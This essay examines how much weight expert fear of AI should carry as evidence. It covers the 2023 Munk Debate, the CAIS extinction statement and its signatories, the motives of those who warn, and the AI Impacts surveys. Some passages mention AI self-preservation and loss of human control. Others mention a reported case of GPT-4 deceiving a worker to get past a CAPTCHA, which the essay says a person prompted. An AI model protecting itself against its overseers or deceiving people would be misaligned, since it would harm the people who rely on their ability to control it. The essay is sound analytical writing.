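# Expert concern as evidence of AI risk: the 2023 Munk Debate exchange

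## The June 2023 debate and the audience vote

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The organiser, Munk Debates, is a Canadian charity that had held debates about twice a year for more than fifteen years. The audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that increases its share of the vote wins.

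The debate came at a time of public alarm. ChatGPT had made AI a household subject. Tegmark and Elon Musk had led a call, backed by more than a thousand scientists, for a moratorium on the largest language models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk (the CAIS Statement), in which prominent researchers and company heads named extinction as a danger. The research group AI Impacts had also asked researchers who published at leading AI venues how likely they thought a disastrous outcome was. Most people in the hall could not check the technical arguments, but they could see that some of the people who build AI were frightened of it, and they had to decide how much weight to give that fear as evidence.

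Deference means moving one's belief towards an expert's because the expert holds it, without judging the expert's reasons. A listener who becomes more worried about AI because Bengio is a great scientist and is worried is deferring to him. This can be sensible, and people do it with doctors every day. A listener who hears Bengio explain that staying in existence would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, and finds the explanation good, is following an argument instead.

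An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate for The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, he paraphrased it as either the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it never regains its course, and called this "a high bar". A world in which people survive but machines make every important decision could still meet this definition. Mitchell, in her interview, described the risk more narrowly as "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity". Part of what Tegmark feared fits Griffiths's definition but not hers.

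### The speakers and the format

Bengio was then a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who had moved into machine learning, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the call for a moratorium. Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and the author of a popular book on AI.

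*The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Munk Debates' notice of the event, prominently featured Bengio's 2018 Turing Award, which he shared with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. By June, Hinton had gone public with his fears about AI and Bengio was also alarmed, but LeCun was coming to Toronto to argue that there was no existential threat. Because the three winners disagreed, deferring to the most decorated expert could not settle the matter.

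Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. This outline comes from Karl von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023); "x-risk" means existential risk. LessWrong is a forum where worry about AI is common, and von Wendt declared a heavy bias towards Bengio and Tegmark, but he thought the moderation was fair.

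### The exchange about experts

In his interview with The Hub, Tegmark brought up the CAIS Statement and said that "a who's who in AI" was now warning of extinction, naming Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He offered the signatures as a reason for hope rather than as proof of danger. When Griffiths asked which opposing argument he gave most credence, Tegmark replied that his pessimism came largely from how flippant researchers had been about the risk, so the signatures gave him hope. To support the danger itself, he cited Alan Turing, who by Tegmark's account wrote in 1951 that a gradual loss of control was the most likely outcome. He also said that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines that master language were decades away, and that "they were all wrong".

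Bengio also appealed to expert opinion, saying that many experts, "including Yann LeCun and Geoff Hinton", thought machines smarter than people could arrive in just a few years. This was a roughly fair account of his opponent LeCun's view on timing, though the two disagreed about what would happen once such machines arrived. In von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions, LeCun accepts that superhuman AI (AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks) is possible in the foreseeable future, but that important elements are missing.

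LeCun answered the worried experts by describing how Hinton, an old friend, had come to his view. He said Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier, when he cut his estimate for human-level AI from fifty or a hundred years to perhaps twenty, and had only then started to think about the consequences. LeCun said others had thought about them for a long time and reached a different view, and that he did not believe at all that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He was treating Hinton as a newcomer to the question of AI's consequences, without disputing his standing as a scientist.

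Mitchell explained how experts could worry even if there were nothing to worry about. She agreed with Griffiths that AI scientists, like other communities, might think their own work exceptional. People want to believe that their work changes the world, she said, and some end up trusting their speculations too much. She added that saying your system could destroy humanity is also "great marketing", though that motive fits company heads much better than a professor like Bengio. She also warned about how stories of AI danger reach the public. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and lied to the worker. Mitchell had looked into it and said that a person had guided the model with prompts throughout and had suggested hiring the worker.

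*Munk Debate on AI*, an October 2025 LessWrong post, directly quotes a few remarks made on stage. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* covers far more of the evening, but it is a machine-generated summary that paraphrases throughout and often doesn't name the speaker, so it is useful for following the order of the arguments but isn't a reliable source for their wording.

According to that digest, Mitchell said in her opening statement that the fear of extinction was unfounded speculation without scientific evidence, and compared the harm it might do with the harm of restricting vaccines because of a baseless rumour. Tegmark began the rebuttals by reversing the burden of proof and asking for extraordinary evidence that AI is *not* a threat. The last rebuttal, which was Mitchell's according to the running order, was that people in the 1950s and 1960s had also forecast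 superintelligent machines that would endanger humanity, and that people who forecast this now are wrong, as their predecessors were.

Von Wendt dismissed this as a mere heuristic, a rule of thumb that people have feared technology before and come through. But a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that Tegmark had opened with a rule of thumb of his own, that human weapons have grown steadily deadlier, from sticks to guns to bombs. The reader thought heuristics were unavoidable with such a speculative event.

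Authority came up directly in the open discussion. In Video Highlight's digest, an unnamed speaker, plainly on the proposing side, says that with so much at stake, people should not dismiss the arguments as science fiction, and should consider different authorities rather than rely on any one figure's opinion. The digest's clearest appeal to expert opinion comes somewhat later, when a speaker, again unnamed, says that those who study the control of superhuman AI expect it to be hard. In the closing statements, Mitchell asked the audience to acknowledge AI's advances "without extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*. Tegmark asked for humility, arguing that scientists had been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

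Neither von Wendt's post nor the digest mentions the CAIS Statement or a survey being cited on stage. One reader who commented on von Wendt's post complained that Tegmark kept appealing to authority, but quoted no instance. Tegmark or Bengio may still have cited the signatories or the survey odds during the debate, but the appeal to the CAIS Statement is on record only from the interview.

The opponents also asked for trust, so a listener inclined to defer could have deferred to either side. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, wrote the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that LeCun's case boiled down to "trust us as engineers and scientists". Gans firmly opposed the resolution both before and after the debate, but LeCun's assurances made him "very nervous" about whether scientists would work out the problems.

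### Bengio's show of hands

In the first version of his table, von Wendt used a figure from the debate, 10 to 50 per cent, as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Bengio asked for a correction in the comments, writing that the figure was for superhuman AI and had nothing to do with the chance of catastrophe. He said it came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, not from his own calculation. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results.) Most of the researchers, he added, had little or no exposure to work on AI safety. Von Wendt thanked him and changed the entry.

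The chance that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe once here, so it can be much smaller than the chance of arrival. If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 10 per cent, the overall chance is 5 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival is only 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 0.05 per cent. The researchers had given a view only on the chance of arrival. LeCun could have accepted their answer without changing his mind, since he also expected such machines and disputed only that they would be dangerous.

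A show of hands is also a rather crude measurement. People can see how their neighbours vote, and Bengio's comment gives neither the number of researchers nor the period they had in mind. Most of them knew little about AI safety, so they had not been picked for being worried, but they also had no special knowledge of the danger. Von Wendt watched the whole debate on video and was on Bengio's side, but still mistook a poll about an invention for a great scientist's estimate of the risk of ruin. Someone who heard the figure once in the hall could easily have made the same mistake.

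Bengio also corrected von Wendt for crediting him and Tegmark with arguing from two decades of research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He said he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade and had only recently begun to write on the subject. His long expertise was in building learning systems, which makes him a strong witness on how fast they are improving. He told The Hub that recent advances, which came from the sheer scale of computing and data, had changed his mind about the danger. By his own account, he was fairly new to the question of whether people could keep control of a superhuman machine.

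### The other arguments

Much of the debate was about the risk itself, not about who believed what. In his interview with The Hub, Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI could relentlessly pursue a goal at odds with ours, a person could use AI to kill as many people as possible, or companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to machines could slowly outcompete those that don't, until people are neither needed nor in charge. Bengio stressed misuse and the tendency of a goal-driven system to protect itself. LeCun thought making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, that would be solved step by step as the machines get smarter. He also thought good people's more powerful AI would be a defence against bad people's AI. Mitchell thought that AI systems have no desires of their own and that society has enough layers of protection to absorb the shock.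 On stage, according to Video Highlight, she added that a machine smarter than us in every respect would hardly be stupid enough to misread what we want, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation and bias.

The speakers were often answering different questions. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it. Bengio thought people had to admit the risk in order to deal with it, and told him that proposing solutions "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Mitchell relied heavily on the claim that superhuman AI was far off, but the resolution set no date. At other times the speakers argued about policy or about which of AI's harms deserves attention first, and someone could hold almost any view on those questions and still think the risk is real. The two sides also used different thresholds. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes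 Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Strictly speaking, both can be right, since a negligible risk can still be above zero. Gans found all four speakers too superficial to convince anyone and attributed much of the disagreement to temperament.

### The vote

Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the resolution and 33 per cent against. Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds depending on how the debate went, and 92 per cent said yes. He later called the 92 per cent result extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to von Wendt.

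The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands but could not make out a clear majority. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people seated behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found nearly a tie. According to the digest by Video Highlight, the moderator provisionally declared a draw and promised to email a ballot within a day to everyone who had bought a ticket.

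Several results circulated after the debate. Von Wendt, writing three days later, saw 61 per cent for and 39 per cent against at the end of the video. A reader commented under his post that the organiser had since published the tallied result, 64 to 36. The 61 was most likely an early count of the emailed ballots. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's page, lists the opponents as winners with a 3-point swing, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog report from the following week, has them gaining 4 points. Rounding would explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, the loss is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, differ by only 3.

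So LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules of the format, but nearly two thirds of those who voted still thought that AI research and development poses an existential threat. A week after the event, the organiser announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023), but three points is the net change, and the figures do not show how many people switched. If the same people voted both times, the share who switched could be as low as 3 per cent, or it could be 20 per cent, if 11.5 per cent turned against the resolution and 8.5 per cent came to support it.

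It is doubtful that the same people voted both times, and the published results don't give the number of replies. If 500 people had answered, and they were a random sample of the hall, the usual margin of error would be about 4 points either way, enough to cover the whole swing. With 1,000 replies it would be about 3. But people who answer an email are not a random sample. Those who felt strongly, or who were annoyed by the first ballot's failure, may have been more likely to reply, and guests who came on someone else's ticket may not have received a ballot. The voters had also had time to go home and talk it over.

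Audience members voted without giving reasons, so even a large and accurately counted swing would not have shown which argument changed their minds. Writing about the debate afterwards, von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's dismissiveness had made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage, and feared that it had hurt her reputation. A reader replied that she had come across as confident and that audiences like confidence. Another reader thought Tegmark's appeals to authority were so poor that he should not have been invited, but still moved somewhat closer to Bengio's view, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points that the reader already knew and agreed with.

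## The 2023 extinction statement and what its signatures show

The CAIS Statement was published 23 days before the four scientists met in Toronto. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence in place of the usual long open letter. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted it short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could still sign together, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Few people at the leading AI companies had signed the March letter from Tegmark's institute, which called for a six-month pause. The May statement did not call for a halt to any work, and the heads of three of those companies, Altman,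 Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed it.

### Who signed

Roose reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The organisers had first shown the statement to a few famous researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning. A week later, the Center reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

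The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the web page that carries the sentence, starts with fifty names. It labels 29 of them "AI Scientists" and the other 21, including Altman, Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben, "Other Notable Figures". Twelve of the 29 give a post at a technology company. The other 17 give only a university, a research body or a nonprofit, though one of them is Hendrycks himself. Further down the full list, the labels are applied more loosely. It includes a director of marketing science at Meta among the AI scientists and the musician Grimes among the notable figures. Many signatories have never studied whether an AI system could escape human control, so the total is a poor guide to how many specialists are worried.

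### What a signature commits a person to

Signatories agree that the danger belongs among the world's priorities. The statement doesn't specify a probability, a date, a way extinction would happen or a policy, so people can sign it whether they think extinction is more likely than not or very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the about eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, roughly the official toll of Covid-19. Someone who reasons this way could rank AI beside pandemics and still be 99.9 per cent confident that humanity will survive it.

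At least one signatory did not believe that AI posed an extinction risk. Two days after the statement's release, Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, was a risk worth serious effort but not panic, which he thought was a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

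Other signatories meant more by it. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described worries ranging from near-term harm to minority groups to later catastrophe in a radio interview carried by Michigan Public (2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists who opposed the statement, guessed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance. They offered no poll to support this, but Schneier wrote that he agreed with it. In its press release, the Center claimed much more for the signatures. The headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and the text credited the signatories with "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures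 can establish that people hold an opinion, but not the size of a risk, especially when the signatories haven't estimated it.

### What the list can and cannot prove

Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues were privately worried. The list of signatures, published on 30 May 2023, is excellent evidence against that belief. It showed that serious AI researchers feared extinction, and that the fear was not confined to outsiders who did not understand the technology.

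The list cannot show what share of researchers agree, because nobody counted those who declined. 350 signatures would be close to a consensus if the organisers had approached 400 people, but only 3.5 per cent if 10,000 researchers had read the sentence. A researcher who didn't sign might have disagreed, disliked group statements, or never received the email. The signatories also didn't decide independently of one another. People who saw Hinton's name, or their own chief executive's, had a reason to sign that was unrelated to their own assessment of the danger.

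Sceptics' claims about how many researchers shared their view were no better founded. Chris Manning, a prominent Stanford researcher on language and AI, said that a "large, quiet majority" of the field was busy building useful software and did not share the alarm. LeCun tweeted that the most common reaction among AI researchers to prophecies of doom was "face palming". The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* contrasted that tweet with the CAIS Statement, but LeCun had posted it earlier in May, according to the International Business Times' *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity*, so it was not a reply to the signatories. Manning and LeCun may have been right about their colleagues, but neither had surveyed them.

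Unlike the list of signatures, a June poll at a Yale meeting of chief executives also counted people who were not worried. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that, of 119 respondents, 42 per cent thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years and 58 per cent were not worried. But the respondents ran companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, and there is no reason to think they knew more about the question than the audience in Toronto did.

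### The researchers who disagreed

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and has taught machine learning to a vast number of people online, replied to the statement in his newsletter the following week. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He accepted that it brought bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power, but thought its benefits far larger, and he compared the alarm to earlier panics over new technology. He also wrote that he really respected Bengio and Hinton, and that his regard for some of the people who were worried made him feel an ethical duty to make sure he understood the risk. He planned to talk to people who could explain it and report back. The signatures led Ng to look into the question again, but not to change his answer.

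LeCun was blunter, calling the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris nine days before the debate. Taylor reports that LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but expected this to take many years and pointed out that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, both core members of Bengio's own institute, Mila, were among the critics who objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Enthusiasts for AI were not the only people who dismissed the risk. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had spent months urging caution about ChatGPT and its rivals, told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for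 now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough.

### The objection from motive

Much of the hostility to the statement was about who had signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that doomsaying about AI "serves your marketing strategy" if you are in Altman's position. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz thought AI executives might be copying Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then been included when the laws were written. Lazar and colleagues agreed that the rules these executives proposed would entrench the executives' own power.

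This is a good objection to treating company heads' signatures as evidence. If Altman would have signed whether or not the danger was real, an outsider learns nothing about the danger from his signature. Disregarding his signature doesn't make the danger any less likely.

The charge of commercial self-interest is much weaker against the professors. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) points out that Bengio was the only one of the three Turing laureates who had never taken a job with a technology giant. Hinton had just left one. In October 2023 Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict rules and shut down competition, according to VentureBeat. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit Ng's theory. That is a fair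 answer about Google. Hinton still had money in the industry, since he had invested in the AI company Cohere (O'Brien, 2023), but it is hard to say which way that would push him, because an investor gains if AI looks powerful and loses if governments restrict it. Academics also have less obvious interests, since AI safety researchers can get grants and attention more easily when the subject looks urgent.

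LeCun sided with Ng, but he did not accuse Hinton of acting for gain. According to Business Insider, LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research and protect their businesses. He accused only Altman, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, of corporate lobbying, The Decoder reported. If LeCun was right, Hinton's warnings had a bad effect on policy, which is a reason to want him to stop giving them but not evidence that he was wrong about the risk.

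A warning can also harm the person who gives it. It may frighten off customers and recruits, and it invites regulation. Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his own industry, and a licensing scheme would have burdened OpenAI as well as other AI companies. It might have burdened smaller rivals more, though, and outsiders can't tell which effect he expected to be larger.

Sceptics who work for AI companies deserve the same suspicion. The Center noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had signed. Meta employed LeCun and was giving away its language models, a strategy that strict rules on open models would have wrecked. Aidan Gomez, who told O'Brien that the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what AI could do, was chief executive of Cohere, which sold AI to cautious businesses and had good reason to want them calm. But a person's employer does not always predict their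 view, since a research scientist at Meta AI is on the Center for AI Safety's full list of signatories.

LeCun has since left Meta, but in May 2026 he was still rejecting extinction fears, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). This counts against the idea that he held the view because Meta paid him, just as Hinton's continued warnings count against the idea that he was promoting Google. In the same interview, quoted by Fortune (2026), LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. He was speaking mainly about job warnings, and by then he had founded an AI company himself. Experts without company posts also disagree, with Russell and Barto on one side and Lajoie and Sridhar on the other.

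### The September 2026 dispute

The argument about motive resumed on a far larger scale in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

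It seems most likely that Hubinger and Coxon both meant what they wrote. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and some people called Hubinger's post a dreadful gaffe while others called it calculated "fear marketing". The marketing explanation is doubtful because a company that wants to impress investors with the power of its product has little to gain from a senior employee's remark that it doesn't know how to control the next version. Coxon had quit his job in the industry and was attacking it. Axios also pointed out that Hinton and others had been giving similar odds for years, so the view did not originate with the share sale.

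Their posts also committed them to much more than signing the CAIS Statement would have. Hubinger gave a probability and a deadline, and he meant literal extinction, whereas others who quote such odds may mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But an estimate can be sincere without being accurate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects figures as high as 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

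### Later declarations

In October 2025 more than a thousand people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The count soon passed 2,000, and The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* lists Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former White House strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. They committed themselves to a policy, which the 2023 signatories had not done. But their signatures are weaker evidence about extinction, because the text also gave economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as grounds for the ban. A person could sign it out of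 concern for jobs while dismissing the risk of extinction.

Hinton and Bannon both signed in 2025, but their signatures alone don't show that they had the same reasons. The same was true of the shorter 2023 statement, which Hinton and Schneier both signed even though Schneier did not believe in the extinction risk. Someone who saw only their names on the list might easily assume that they agreed about the danger.

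## The AI Impacts surveys: the questions, the answers and the dispute

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can count researchers who are not worried, if they reply. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. When AI Impacts asked in October 2023 what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, only 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent chose a faster one, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The questions differ, and the respondents may too, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers do seem warier now than they were around the time of the Toronto debate, but their support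 for a slowdown does not show how likely they think extinction is.

AI Impacts asks for odds, and has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the work, answered its critics in *FAQ*, an October 2025 post on the organisation's blog (Grace, 2025). She wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but that post was still the newest on the blog in mid-April 2026. The latest odds it has published are therefore three years old.

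A larger 2025 survey by a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers were very different from a fixation on existential threats. This conflicts with the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Grace also points out that only 4 per cent of the people invited to the London survey replied.

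### The 2022 questions

The 2022 survey was the latest available when the four speakers met in Toronto. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, it asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent; 48 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent, and 25 per cent gave it zero. The mean was 14 per cent,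 because a minority gave very high figures. The mean for "extremely good" was 24 per cent.

"Extremely bad" is vague, so AI Impacts also randomly assigned some respondents one of two more direct questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The 2023 survey repeated all these questions and added a version limited to the next 100 years.

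| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is extremely bad | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

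In 2022, the median answer to the control question was higher than the median answer to the broader question about AI causing extinction. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. No respondent was being illogical, since each saw only one of the two questions, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent.

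AI Impacts offers two explanations. One is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because it resembles a familiar picture. Losing control of a machine is a familiar story, so mentioning it may make the outcome seem more likely than the phrase "future AI advances" does. This would be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. The other explanation is sampling noise. Because people favour round numbers, a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few more of them choose 10. In 2023 the share giving at least 10 per cent was just 4 points higher on the control question, yet the median doubled. The groups in 2022 were small enough that chance alone could easily have produced an 11-point gap. The 2023 survey found the same order with far more answers, which makes a framing effect somewhat more likely, but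 chance could still explain a 4-point gap.

### From the median to the slogan

In an April 2023 essay for Time, Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He compared this to half of all astronomers saying the same about an approaching asteroid. The claim was already circulating widely.

The slogan has some basis in the 2022 results. Half of those who answered the control question gave 10 per cent or more, and so did nearly half of those who answered the question about long-run effects. But a speaker who used the plain question about extinction or disempowerment could have said only that half saw a chance of at least 5 per cent. The slogan also described the survey's respondents as "AI researchers" in general and left out disempowerment. A respondent who expected humanity to survive under the permanent rule of machines could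 have answered 10 per cent without expecting anybody to die.

Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in her newsletter that same month, two months before she debated Tegmark. She traced it to the control question, which only 162 people had answered, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. She was right to object to the slogan, but its main weakness is that 83 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. The small number of answers matters much less. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw the question, so the 162 answers give the share among all respondents to within about 8 points. The 559 answers to the question about long-run effects also gave almost the same share.

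Some later writers have quoted the surveys more carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, attributes the 38 per cent figure from 2023 to survey respondents and states its condition, that AI able to outperform people at every task has been developed.

### The researchers who did not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Simple arithmetic, which is not AI Impacts' own, shows how large it could be in principle. In 2022, 48 per cent of 559 answers is about 268 people. If none of the other researchers contacted shared their worry, only 6 per cent of the whole group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. If all of the others shared it, 93 per cent did. (A rougher version, which treats all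 738 respondents as having answered the question, gives 8 and 91 per cent.)

A bigger survey reduces the effect of chance, but only a higher response rate can narrow the bounds. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published the year before in any of six leading venues. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. The same calculation gives bounds of 6 and 91 per cent.

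Neither extreme is believable, and several facts narrow the range. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages of questions, and human extinction first came up on the third. The other 15,000 or so people invited never opened the survey, and most of them had little way of knowing that it would ask about extinction, though some may have guessed from Grace's name or the links to earlier surveys.

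It is also unlikely that unworried people gave up halfway through the 2023 survey, because 95 per cent of respondents finished it. Grace cites this figure in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer the charge that people dropped out, and for 2023 it is convincing. But the slogan comes from the 2022 survey, which only 73 per cent finished. In that survey, 179 of the 738 respondents did not answer the question about long-run effects. If all 179 had been unworried, counting them would lower the 48 per cent to 36. The published share dropped to 38 per cent in 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT and the CAIS Statement had made fear of AI far more visible. Better completion may partly explain the drop, though nobody has shown that it does.

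Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the others, and women 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most of these traits had no clear connection with how people answered, although women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. This is somewhat reassuring, but respondents' views on extinction may still differ from those of non-respondents, since two researchers with the same job and the same number of citations can disagree completely about it.

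Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, but they are a small group. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would be among them. Other people stay away because they dislike the subject. AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024. Only twelve gave them, and two of those mentioned consequences they feared from such research.

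*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the speakers began, their median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the audience had also chosen to attend because of the subject. If the AI Impacts respondents had been as strongly self-selected for worry, their median would probably have been much higher than 5 per cent.

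If, more modestly, researchers who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome had been twice as likely as everyone else to reply in 2023, the true share among those contacted would be about 23 per cent, not 38. The slogan would then be badly wrong, but nearly one in four researchers at the leading venues would still have seen a substantial risk.

### The objections to the questions

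The 2023 results appeared in January 2024 and later in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

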